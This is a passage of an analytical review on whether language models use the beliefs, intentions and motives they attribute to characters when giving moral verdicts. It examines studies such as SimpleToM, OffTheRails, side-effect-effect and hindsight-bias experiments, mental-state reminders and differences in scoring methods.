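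### No story has an aware character

No SimpleToM character is aware of the problem, so a model that gives fixed answers can get a perfect score or show a large gap between the awareness and judgment questions. A model that always answered "no" to the awareness question and "not reasonable" to the judgment question would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. It would appear to understand the character's mind perfectly but fail completely to use that understanding, even if it had not read the story.

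Some scores come close to this pattern. Claude 3 Opus got 98.3% and 9.6%, and GPT-oss-20B, in the follow-up by Saxena and colleagues, got 100% and 3.1%. Llama 3.2 1B's results are suspicious for another reason. It scored 91.8% on awareness, above the much more capable o3-mini's 85.4%, but did no better than chance on judgment. It probably isn't better than o3-mini at working out what people know, so a tendency to answer "no" may account for much of its awareness score. If so, its 42-point gap is weak evidence about whether it uses beliefs.

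Gu and colleagues say they left out aware characters because, when a character knows the truth, the character's belief and the facts lead to the same answer, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model used. This limits what any one story can show, but comparing answers to aware and unaware versions of the same story can show which the model used.

Two extra versions of the shopper's story would separate the main possibilities. In one, she opens the can and finds the mould before paying. In the other, the chips are fine and she has no reason to doubt them.

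| How the model judges | Mouldy, shopper unaware | Mouldy, shopper aware | Chips fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what she knows | Reasonable | Not reasonable | Reasonable |
| By the facts | Not reasonable | Not reasonable | Reasonable |
| Always disapproves | Not reasonable | Not reasonable | Not reasonable |

SimpleToM contains only the first of these versions, in which a model that judges by the facts gives the same answer as one that always disapproves.

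When the question is reworded to ask whether it was wrong to pay, the correct answer is "no", so a model that habitually said "no" would score close to 100%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all stayed below 30%, so that habit doesn't explain their verdicts. They may still tend to disapprove whenever a story mentions something bad. All three also made many mistakes on the behaviour questions, which is evidence against fixed answers as the full explanation.

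The severity of the hidden problem could provide another test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the stories from 1 to 5 for how harmful and how unethical they were. Gu and colleagues released these ratings with the dataset but did not compare them with the models' verdicts. The shopper is unaware of the problem whether the bag contains mould or fried rats. If a model calls her unreasonable more often when it contains rats, her knowledge can't explain the difference, so the facts themselves are influencing the verdict. If severity makes no difference, a general tendency to call acts unreasonable becomes a more likely explanation.

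The scoring method can also determine, at least for a small model, whether the model appears to be guessing or making systematic errors. Gu and colleagues had each model write its answer, and Llama 3.1 8B got 54.6% on judgment. The same model got 26.2% when Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

### Not using the belief, or not thinking of it

If the low judgment scores are real errors and the models understood the question, there are two possible explanations, as with the children. A model might give the shopper's ignorance too little weight, or it might take what she knows into account only when asked about it.

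Wagner, Alon and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Mind Your Theory*. They divide theory of mind into two steps, deciding whether and how to think about someone's mental state and then drawing the right conclusion about it. They argue that many tests examine only the second step. The awareness question in SimpleToM is a clear example, because it directs the model to the shopper's knowledge and names the fact she might be missing. With the judgment question, the model has to work out for itself that her knowledge matters. A high awareness score therefore shows that the model can infer what she knows when asked, but doesn't establish that it had done so when it gave its verdict.

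In one question put to GPT-4o, a neighbour sees Emily carrying her toolbox to the community garden with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would call animal control out of concern for safety, because there was a dangerous snake in the toolbox. The answer mentioned what the neighbour might do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, but did not address whether the neighbour could know. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly answered that the neighbour was unaware. This question was about behaviour, but a model could reach a harsh moral verdict in the same way.

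The way Gu and colleagues made the stories also suggests that models can apply a character's ignorance when the prompt points it out. The models that wrote the stories, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were told that the character did not know about the problem and asked to write what the character would do next. What they wrote often satisfied three human checkers. Yet GPT-4o chose the correct action only half the time when answering questions about the finished stories. Writing a story and answering a question about it are different tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the idea that the model often fails to consider what the character knows. Reminding models of their answer about the character's awareness usually improves their verdicts, which also fits this idea.

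However, a model may not use a mental state even when it is available. *DialToM* (2026) gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro a profile of a person's mental states and asked them to choose how a conversation would continue. In a sample of 50 written reasoning traces from each model, five of GPT-5's did not engage with the profile at all. The task involved no moral verdict, and another language model assessed the traces, but the result suggests that models sometimes overlook a mental state they have been given.

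### Which models the evidence covers

The newest model that Gu and colleagues tested is the August 2025 version of GPT-5. No published SimpleToM results appear to cover anything newer, so all the tested models were more than a year old by December 2026. Among OpenAI's models, judgment scores rose from 15.3% for GPT-4o to 26.7% for GPT-4.5 and 40.0% for GPT-5, but o1-preview had already reached 59.5% in 2024, so it would be risky to extend the trend to current models. Some later researchers have used only part of the dataset. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), for example, kept the behaviour questions and left out the judgment questions.

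Newer models track beliefs much better than older ones. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results on a test that gives a model credit only if it answers every variant of a question correctly. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3%. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also score above 60%, compared with 87.5% for people. But these gains don't show whether the gap in SimpleToM has closed. GPT-4o already answered 95.6% of the awareness questions correctly, so mistakes about awareness can explain only a small part of its poor verdicts.

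## Verdicts compared with the intentions and motives a model attributes

SimpleToM asked models what a character knew. Other researchers have asked what a character intended or wanted, collected a moral rating of the same story, and reported how closely the two are related. As with the regression on Mara's ratings, a close relation could mean that the model bases its verdict on its attribution, that it fits the attribution to the verdict, or that something in the story affects both. Most of these studies can't distinguish these explanations, though some of their details favour one.

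### Intention and permissibility in OffTheRails

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 whether an act was permissible and whether the agent intended the resulting harm. Every story in their benchmark, OffTheRails, contains an action, a good result and a harm. The harm is either a means to the good result or a side effect. It is either avoidable or bound to happen anyway, and the agent either causes it or fails to prevent it. Combining these three factors gives eight versions of each story.

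GPT-4 wrote the details, and the researchers combined them into 400 items from 50 scenarios. GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects distinct when it wrote both at once, so the researchers had it write them separately. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but the work will temporarily close a well-loved recreation space. In the unavoidable version, a city mandate would close the space whatever Noor did.

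They tested 80 items from ten scenarios on 100 people. People rated the harm as more intended when it was a means (by 0.19 points) and when it was avoidable (by 0.33), and they rated the act as less permissible in the same cases (by 0.09 and 0.24). Both models' ratings moved in the same directions. Across items, both models also tended to rate an act as less permissible when they rated the harm as more intended, but this correlation was weaker than in people. Part of the reason may be that the models often refused the intention question by giving a neutral answer, or chose the lowest rating, so their intention ratings varied too little to correlate strongly with their permissibility ratings.

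Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because the features that varied between versions could affect each rating directly. It is worse to cause a harm that would not otherwise have happened, whatever the agent intended. Here are invented ratings for eight items:

| | Intention | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Four avoidable harms | 3.0, 3.2, 3.0, 3.2 | 2.8, 2.8, 3.0, 3.0 |
| Four unavoidable harms | 2.0, 2.2, 2.0, 2.2 | 3.8, 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 |

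The correlation is −0.96 across all eight items but exactly zero within each row. A model could produce these ratings by answering each question based only on whether the harm was avoidable. Testers should therefore also report the correlation within each version of the story.

They can also compare the sizes of the effects. If these features affected permissibility only through intention, every change to the story should lower permissibility in the same proportion as it raises intention. In the human data, permissibility fell by 0.47 points for each point that intention rose when the harm was a means, and by 0.73 when it was avoidable. These estimates are too uncertain to show a real difference, but with more items the same comparison could rule out a model that relies on intention alone.

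*Off The Rails* (Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the benchmark, used stories in which the harm ranged from demolishing a historic building to killing a child. On a 5-point scale, people rated harm used as a means as 0.33 points more intended than harm that was a side effect, but their permissibility ratings showed no clear difference. GPT-4's intention ratings also shifted consistently, while its permissibility ratings did not. The researchers suspect that the severity of the harm dominated the verdicts, and the later version used only mild harms. Intention may still have affected permissibility in the earlier stories, but the wide variation in severity would have made its effect hard to see.

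### Motives and moral character in a whistleblowing case

A model can give a verdict close to people's while attributing quite different motives to the person being judged. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story in which a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

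Raters scored twelve statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, three each on duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility, such as wanting to humiliate others. They also scored 16 character traits, such as honest, kind and loyal, so the verdict was about character, not blame. All the scales ran from 1 to 6. The human ratings came from two published samples, of 125 and 742 people, who read slightly different wordings. Five models each answered 200 times per version and wording, each time in the role of a person of a given age and gender.

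The models ranked the four versions much as people did. With the first wording, the correlations between their average character ratings and people's were at least 0.90. But each correlation rests on only four averages and can be high even when a model's ratings differ greatly from people's. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92, yet it rated the physician who kept quiet and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08), while people rated them 2.70 and 3.38.

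The motives differed much more. This table shows how the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet:

| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | −0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +2.60 | +3.52 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.20 | +0.49 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.73 | −3.07 |
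| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +3.62 | +3.93 |
| Character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +2.27 | +2.61 |

Every model thought a physician who reported the fraud was keener to help others, but people did not. People also suspected the physician of more hostility, while the models' hostility ratings rose less or fell. Averaged over all versions, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and hostility 1.07 points lower.

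Wu and Dreher then used regression to test whether the character ratings depended on the motives. Among people who had read the same version, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, with the other motives held fixed. In most of the models, the change was between −0.07 and +0.01. The difference from people was statistically significant in four of the five models, but that count is not robust. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random subsets of the models' answers, matched in size to the human samples, GPT-4o's difference was significant in only 59% of them. The difference for the fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was just short of significance in the main analysis (p = .051). It was significant in every subset, but far from significant (p = .714) when the researchers left out two versions in which the model's duty ratings never varied.

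Comparing averages between versions gives a very different impression. The next table, calculated from the published averages for the first wording, shows what changed when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper instead of the authorities.

| | Hostility | Character |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.30 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4o | +0.43 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.94 | −0.58 |
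| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.14 | −0.90 |
| People | +1.18 | −0.67 |

The more a model's hostility rating rose, the more its character rating fell, without exception. The models may have marked Dr Bauer down for hostility, but going to a newspaper may also seem disloyal or rash whatever the motive, and that could lower the character rating and raise the hostility rating separately. In most models, the two ratings are only weakly related among answers to the same version, where Dr Bauer always does the same thing.

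The weak relation within versions may be misleading too, because the models used so little of the scale. Each model gave the maximum of 6 to all three duty statements in between 45% and 71% of its answers. The models' average hostility ratings for a physician who reported the fraud ranged from 1.08 to 2.63, while people's reached 3.74. Moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" that Dr Bauer wanted to harm others may affect anyone's view of his character much less than moving from "disagree" to "agree". If so, a model could weigh hostility exactly as people do and still show a weaker relation, because its ratings rarely go above "disagree". Researchers could check this by recalculating the human figure using only people who also gave low hostility ratings.

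The models' low hostility ratings would explain little of their kinder verdicts. GPT-4o rated the physician who went to the newspaper 1.13 points higher on character than people did, and 1.92 points lower on hostility. If each point of hostility lowers the character rating by 0.14 points, the difference in hostility accounts for only about 0.27 of the 1.13 points.

Wu and Dreher warn that ratings produced in one reply can't show that a model inferred a motive and then used it. Each model gave all 28 ratings at once, motives first, so its motive ratings could have influenced the character ratings that followed. A different experiment could test for this influence by keeping the prompt identical and having the model answer without reasoning first. The motive ratings would then vary only through random sampling, and any tendency for the character ratings to vary with them would have to come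 from the numbers the model had just written. Even then, the model might be continuing a pattern of high or low numbers without regard to what they meant. Wu and Dreher varied the rater's description and the order of the statements between replies, so their results don't isolate this effect.

The charitable motives also appear in newer models and when each motive is rated separately. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, put each motive statement in a separate prompt to four newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four still rated a physician who reported the fraud as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. The study did not ask for character ratings, so it is unclear whether these models' verdicts depend on the motives they attribute.

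### When the verdict may shape the attribution

In a story that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and starts the programme, which does harm it. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and he is just as indifferent. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, recount that 82% of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

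Psychologists call this the side-effect effect. The chairman has the same foresight and indifference in both versions, so whether the side effect is morally good or bad seems to change what people say about his mind. It can affect attributions of belief as well as intention. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* cites evidence that people are more willing to say the chairman *knew* about the outcome when it is harmful.

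Researchers disagree about the cause. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* argues that emotion leads people to call the harm intentional, while a separate judgment about what is statistically normal leads them to deny that the help was intentional. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* argues that emotion does not explain morality's influence on these answers. The effect may not require a moral verdict, because a chairman who goes ahead despite a strong reason to stop shows that he is willing to do harm, while one who goes ahead with a harmless plan does not show a similar willingness to help.

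Almeida and colleagues collected 100 answers to the story from each of four 2023 models. As in the human study, they asked how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, and then whether he had acted intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always called the harm intentional and the help unintentional. Llama 2 Chat 70B showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

The direction of the effect is hard to infer from such uniform answers, however strong the effect looks. If a model always calls the harm intentional, nobody can check whether it does so more often when it blames the chairman more. Claude 2.1's blame and praise ratings differed much less between the two versions than the other models' did, but its answers about intention were just as extreme. This hints that the strength of a model's verdict does not determine its answer about intention, although a mild verdict might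 be enough to trigger the effect.

Asking about blame first may also have influenced the second answer. A later study avoided this by asking only about intention.

### How fine-tuning strengthens the side-effect effect

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared pretrained models with fine-tuned versions. Pretrained models have only learned to predict text, and fine-tuning trains them further to follow instructions. The study used 80 scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects than for helpful ones.

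| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios showed a difference of 3.15. Fine-tuning increased the effect in all six models. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that models acquire the bias mainly in fine-tuning, which rewards consistent judgments that people like. But a pretrained model may just be bad at answering rating questions. The pretrained models' average ratings all fell between 3.5 and 5.6 for both harm and help, roughly what near-arbitrary answers would produce. Fine-tuning may therefore have revealed an asymmetry the models had already learned from human writing, by teaching them to answer the question.

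Raimondi and colleagues also tried to locate the effect within the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes its results, called activations, to the next. The researchers gave the same scenario to the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the pretrained model's, and let the fine-tuned model finish, repeating this for every layer. At the layer where the replacement had the most effect, the difference between harm and help fell to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. The activations for harmful and helpful scenarios also differed most in the middle-to-late layers of the fine-tuned models. The researchers conclude that the effect is localised in a few of these layers.

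That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The activations at one layer contain the results of all earlier layers, so replacing them undoes everything fine-tuning changed up to that point. The effect could have built up gradually over many layers. The figures are also the smallest differences found at any layer, and with more than 30 layers, one difference may be close to zero partly by chance. The patched models lost at most 1.5 percentage points on average across four general benchmarks, so the replacement did not break them. But the pretrained models did well on those benchmarks too, so the scores don't show that the patched models still understood the rating question.

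Nobody asked these models for a verdict, so the side-effect effect doesn't depend on one they had already written down. It may still depend on an unstated moral evaluation. Researchers could next ask the patched models how much blame Bill deserves. If the models still blamed him as heavily as before, although they no longer called harmful side effects more intentional than helpful ones, their blame could not depend much on their answers about intention. If they blamed him less, both answers would probably depend on something that fine-tuning had changed.

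### Foresight, negligence and blame after a bad outcome

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think, once they know that something went wrong, that it was likely all along. It could lead a model to attribute more foresight to a character after an accident. Almeida and colleagues tested the same four models on stories from Kneer and Skoczeń's study of the bias in humans. Each model first estimated how likely a bad outcome was. It then saw its own estimate and either a bad or a neutral ending, and answered six questions in one reply about how likely the bad outcome had been, how far the agent had good reason to think it would not happen, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

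GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave harsher answers to all six questions after a bad ending than after a neutral one. The differences ranged from 1.4 to 6 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.83 for people. But the models' answers varied about half as much as people's, which makes the same difference larger in standard deviations.

A judge can sensibly revise the probability somewhat after a bad outcome, because the outcome is evidence that the risk was high. Suppose the judge thinks the risk was either 10% or 50% and considers both equally likely, so the best estimate is 30%. After the bad outcome, the higher figure becomes five times as likely as the lower one, and the estimate rises to 43%. But the outcome gives no new information about what the agent could have known beforehand, so it is harder to justify revising one's view of the agent's reasons.

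In this experiment, the outcome changed the ratings of foresight, negligence and blame together. The models may have inferred from the bad outcome that the agent should have foreseen it, and blamed the agent for that. Or they may have blamed the agent because of the harm and adjusted the other answers to match. *Moral judgment as information processing* cites a study of people in which judgments of negligence accounted for the outcome's effect on blame.

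A second experiment helps separate these possibilities by having each model rate both endings side by side. GPT-4's ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed reliably between the endings, and it put the probability at 50% for both in all 99 valid replies. But its ratings of blame and punishment were still clearly higher after the bad ending. So the outcome could raise the blame GPT-4 assigned without raising the foresight or negligence it attributed. Claude 2.1 showed a similar contrast. The table gives the difference between its ratings for the bad and neutral endings, in standard deviations.

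| Claude 2.1's rating | Saw one ending | Saw both endings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reason to expect harm | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

When Claude 2.1 saw both endings, the outcome had much less effect on what it said about the agent's foresight and care, but more effect on blame. If the outcome had affected blame only through judgments of foresight and care, its effect on blame should have shrunk too. People show a milder version of this pattern, with small differences between the endings on everything except blame and punishment. These results show that the outcome also affected blame in another way, though the models may still have considered foresight when judging blame.

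The other two models fit this pattern less well. Showing Llama 2 both endings increased the effect on every measure except the agent's reasons. When shown one ending, Gemini Pro changed its answers about probability and the agent's reasons but not its ratings of negligence or blame. It may have revised its view of the agent's foresight without using that view in its verdict, but only 28 of its 100 replies were valid, too few to detect a moderate change in blame.

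### Testing the direction

In all these studies, a model's attributions and verdicts often agree, but this is weak evidence of carry-over because nobody tested which influences the other. A test would have to change what the character wants or knows while keeping the act and its outcome the same.

Wu and Shi found that one added sentence could change the motive Gemma 4 12B attributed to a character. They gave the model a similar story about an insurance employee called Stephan and asked it to complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". It named a hostile motive in at most 1% of its completions, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues raised the model's figure to between 55% and 93%, depending on whether he reported them and to whom. With a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair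 instead, the figure was 7% or less.

The grudge changes the motive the model attributes to Stephan but not what he does. A tester could therefore ask for a rating of his character with and without the grudge, in conversations that contain no question about motives. If the rating stayed the same, the model would probably not be using the motive. If it fell, that would be evidence that the model uses the motive, although hostility alone might not explain the fall. A similar sentence in the physician's story also lowered Gemma's ratings of duty and the wish to help, and a model might give someone a lower character rating simply for holding a grudge.

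*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) did change what a character knew. Models' average rating of patients' responsibility for habits such as heavy drinking was almost the same as people's (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But while 67.6% of people would give a scarce kidney to the patient without such a habit, most models' answers favoured choosing at random and described deciding by past behaviour as unfair.

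To vary knowledge, the study described a patient who either knew that the habit could cause kidney failure, did not know but could easily have found out, or neither knew nor had easy access to the information. People's ratings of responsibility and fault barely changed. The models' ratings fell sharply when the patient had no easy way of finding out, so their verdicts depended partly on the patient's situation. But their ratings hardly differed between the first two patients, who provide the closest test of whether belief itself matters because both had access to the information and only one knew of the risk. The models may have treated failing to find out as negligent and as bad as knowing, or their verdicts may have depended on what information was available rather than on what the patient believed. Hosseini and colleagues did not ask the models what the patient believed or how careless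 the ignorance was. The answers would help to decide between these explanations.

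## Giving the model its own belief answer before the verdict

When a model judges an honest mistake harshly, a tester can show the model its earlier answer about what the person knew and ask for the verdict again. This mental-state reminder is a possible remedy and can also help diagnose the error. If the new verdict is appropriate, the model could already infer the person's belief but probably didn't use it in the first verdict. If the verdict stays harsh, something else may have outweighed the belief, or the model may have interpreted the question differently or failed to derive a verdict from the belief.

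### Reminders, instructions and reasoning on SimpleToM

Gu and colleagues tested this on SimpleToM, whose stories include one where a shopper buys chips without knowing they are mouldy. They gave the model the story, the awareness question and its own answer, then asked whether the purchase was reasonable. They also tried a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) telling the model to consider everyone's mental state, and a request to think step by step. In a stronger version of each, they also told the model to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on reasonableness.

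| Help given | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 15.3 | 10.0 |
| Mental-state reminder | 84.1 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| System prompt about mental states | 27.1 | 14.9 | 9.9 |
| System prompt that also mentions awareness | 52.2 | 20.5 | 15.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.4 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning about awareness | 77.8 | 86.7 | 79.9 |
| Reminder and reasoning about awareness | 96.5 | 94.7 | 90.7 |

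The reminder corrected most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong verdicts, which suggests that the model had mainly failed to use the belief. The other two models' errors need a different explanation. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o gave the wrong verdict in 57.8% of stories, although its answer about awareness was wrong in only 4.4%. So in at least 53% of stories, GPT-4o was given its own correct answer and still called the behaviour unreasonable. The minimum is 72% for Llama 3.1 405B and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

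These two models did use the reminder when predicting behaviour. GPT-4o's score on those questions rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Llama 3.1 405B's from 58.2% to 89.5%. Both could also reach the right verdict in about 80% of stories or more when told to reason about awareness. That leaves two explanations. The mould may have outweighed the shopper's ignorance until the models reasoned explicitly about that ignorance. Or the models may have taken "reasonable" to mean "wise, given the facts", and the instruction to think about awareness may have made clear which meaning Gu and colleagues intended.

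The general system prompt changed the verdicts no more than chance variation would. Gu and colleagues found the combination in the last row by searching through many prompts, apparently on the same stories they scored it on, so its results may be slightly inflated. They also knew while searching that the right verdict was always "reasonable".

### What the models wrote when asked to reason

General step-by-step reasoning helped much less than reasoning about awareness. GPT-4o's prediction that Emily's neighbour would report the snake hidden in her toolbox suggests why.

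GPT-4o first wrote that the toolbox contained the snake, and then that the neighbour could see Emily carrying the box. Its mistake came in the third step, where it inferred that the neighbour would be concerned about safety because the box contained a dangerous snake, a fact known only to the reader. It then rejected the correct answer, that the neighbour would offer to help carry the box, because the neighbour might get bitten. When Gu and colleagues prompted it to think about awareness, GPT-4o wrote in its first step that the neighbour didn't know about the snake, and it chose the correct answer.

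In their other example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet harshly judged the coworker who invited William to play volleyball despite his spider bite. When also given the reminder, Claude first said that the coworker was probably unaware of the bite, then reached the opposite verdict. The reminder seems to have settled whether the coworker knew, which the model had otherwise reconsidered while judging. Similarly, Yamin and colleagues found that a model's probability estimates changed once it also had to make a decision.

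Gu and colleagues chose both examples as illustrations, but the scores are also consistent with the idea that a model can reason at length about a story without considering what the character knows, and that such reasoning does little to improve its verdict.

### Worked examples and weight updates in three small models

Saxena and colleagues tested two hypotheses about the gap between attributing mental states and applying them. Under the first, capacity limitation, models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction or judgment. Under the second, latent competence, they have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it consistently in ordinary use. If the second is correct, the right kind of help should recover much of the lost performance.

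They tested three open-weight models on SimpleToM and three other benchmarks without verdict questions. Besides reminders, they tried showing the model a worked example, which was a behaviour question from the same family of scenarios with its correct answer. They also tried a brief weight update, in which they added a small set of adjustable weights to the top quarter of the model's layers and trained them for three steps to make the correct answer to the same example more likely. They reset these weights before each new question.

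Each cell gives the percentage correct on behaviour, then on reasonableness.

| Help given | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 / 74.0 | 28.9 / 26.2 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 46.6 / 74.4 | 32.7 / 38.3 | 71.8 / 8.0 |
| Reminder | 62.0 / 85.4 | 63.2 / 34.0 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Worked example | 60.5 / 45.4 | 66.0 / 14.0 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
| Weight update | 55.0 / 74.5 | 37.1 / 26.4 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
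| Reminder and weight update | 66.4 / 86.4 | 69.7 / 33.7 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

Improving a model's predictions of behaviour did not guarantee more accurate verdicts. The worked example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its score on reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern. Llama's overall score, which also counts awareness, still rose from 51.5% to 59.8%.

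The example demonstrated a prediction, so it is unsurprising that predictions improved more than verdicts. It is less clear why the verdicts got worse. GPT-oss-20B's verdicts, however, improved, and rose further, to 42.2%, when the example came from a different family of scenarios. Saxena and colleagues caution that this experiment didn't isolate how much an example simply makes the model favour one answer.

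The weight updates improved the verdicts only slightly. Alone, they added 0.2 to 2.2 points, and combined with a reminder they changed the score by about one point or less. To check whether the correct answers mattered in training, Saxena and colleagues also trained the models on only the text of the example stories. This gave overall SimpleToM scores 1.8 to 2.5 points lower than training on the answers did.

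They conclude that some failures are recoverable, as the latent-competence hypothesis predicts, but that capacity limits remain possible. This seems right for behaviour. For reasonableness, the evidence of latent competence is weak in two of the three models, because Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20B stayed below the 50% expected from guessing whatever help they had. On DynToM, the benchmark about changing mental states, the models scored only 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5% overall even when given a table of each character's correct mental states. A correct attribution may therefore not be enough for a small model to draw the right conclusion from it. But a score below chance could also come from a bias towards one answer, which neither hypothesis covers.

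### Why the same model gets different baselines

Before any help, the scores that Saxena and colleagues report differ greatly from those of Gu and colleagues for the same two models:

| | Awareness | Behaviour | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gu and colleagues | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Gu and colleagues | 76.4 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
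| Qwen 2.5 7B, Saxena and colleagues | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |

Llama gives the better verdicts in one study and Qwen in the other. The difference in scoring method is a likely cause. Gu and colleagues had each model write the letter of its answer, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the options. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares scoring labels with scoring the text of the options and finds that a model's predictions can change with the method.

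The methods can disagree, as an example with invented numbers shows. After the word "Answer:", a model might put most of its probability on the letters A and B. It gives "Reasonable" 5% and "Not" 4%, and if it has written "Not", it gives "reasonable" 90%. "Not reasonable" then has a probability of 0.04 × 0.9 = 3.6%, so "Reasonable" scores higher. But an extra word can only lower an option's probability, so some evaluations, such as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), average the logarithm of the probability over the words or word pieces in each option. Here, that average is −3.0 for "Reasonable" and −1.7 for "Not reasonable", so "Not reasonable" scores higher. The letter the model would have written could agree with either verdict. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) calls the choice between such corrections partly arbitrary and notes that it affects how models rank.

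Saxena and colleagues did not correct for length, which should favour "Reasonable", the shorter and correct option. That could explain why Qwen's verdicts look so much better in their study, but not why Llama's look worse. Llama's answers moved towards "No" on awareness and "Not reasonable" on the verdict, so the study's method may have revealed or strengthened a preference for negative wording.

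Scoring may not be the only cause, because the prompts also differed. In *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered by letter on 297 of the stories and averaged 56.7% across behaviour and reasonableness. That is closer to the 46.6% average from Gu and colleagues than to the 27.5% from Saxena and colleagues, but it is still 10 points higher than Gu and colleagues' average, even though both studies used letters.

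Whether a reminder seems to help depends on the baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reminder lowered the score on reasonableness from 54.6% to 27.2% in one study and raised it from 26.2% to 34.0% in the other. The step-by-step results aren't comparable either, because Saxena and colleagues seem to have added the instruction and scored the options immediately, without letting the model write any reasoning.

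### What else a reminder does

Reminding a model of the belief also suggests that the belief matters, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. On SimpleToM, this nearly gives away the answer, since every character is unaware and every correct verdict is "reasonable". The reminder also repeats the hidden problem, which could make a model judge more harshly. Finally, it puts the word "No" shortly before the verdict, and Armstrong's experiments with inserted answers showed that an earlier "yes" or "no" can shift a later one.

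A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model used the belief, as GPT-3.5's results show. It answered only 36.5% of the awareness questions correctly, so in most stories it was reminded of its answer that the character knew about the problem. Its score on reasonableness still rose from 29.1% to 53.0%. So in at least 16.5% of the stories, it called the act reasonable just after being reminded of its answer that the character knew. SimpleToM counts those verdicts as correct, although they conflict with that answer.

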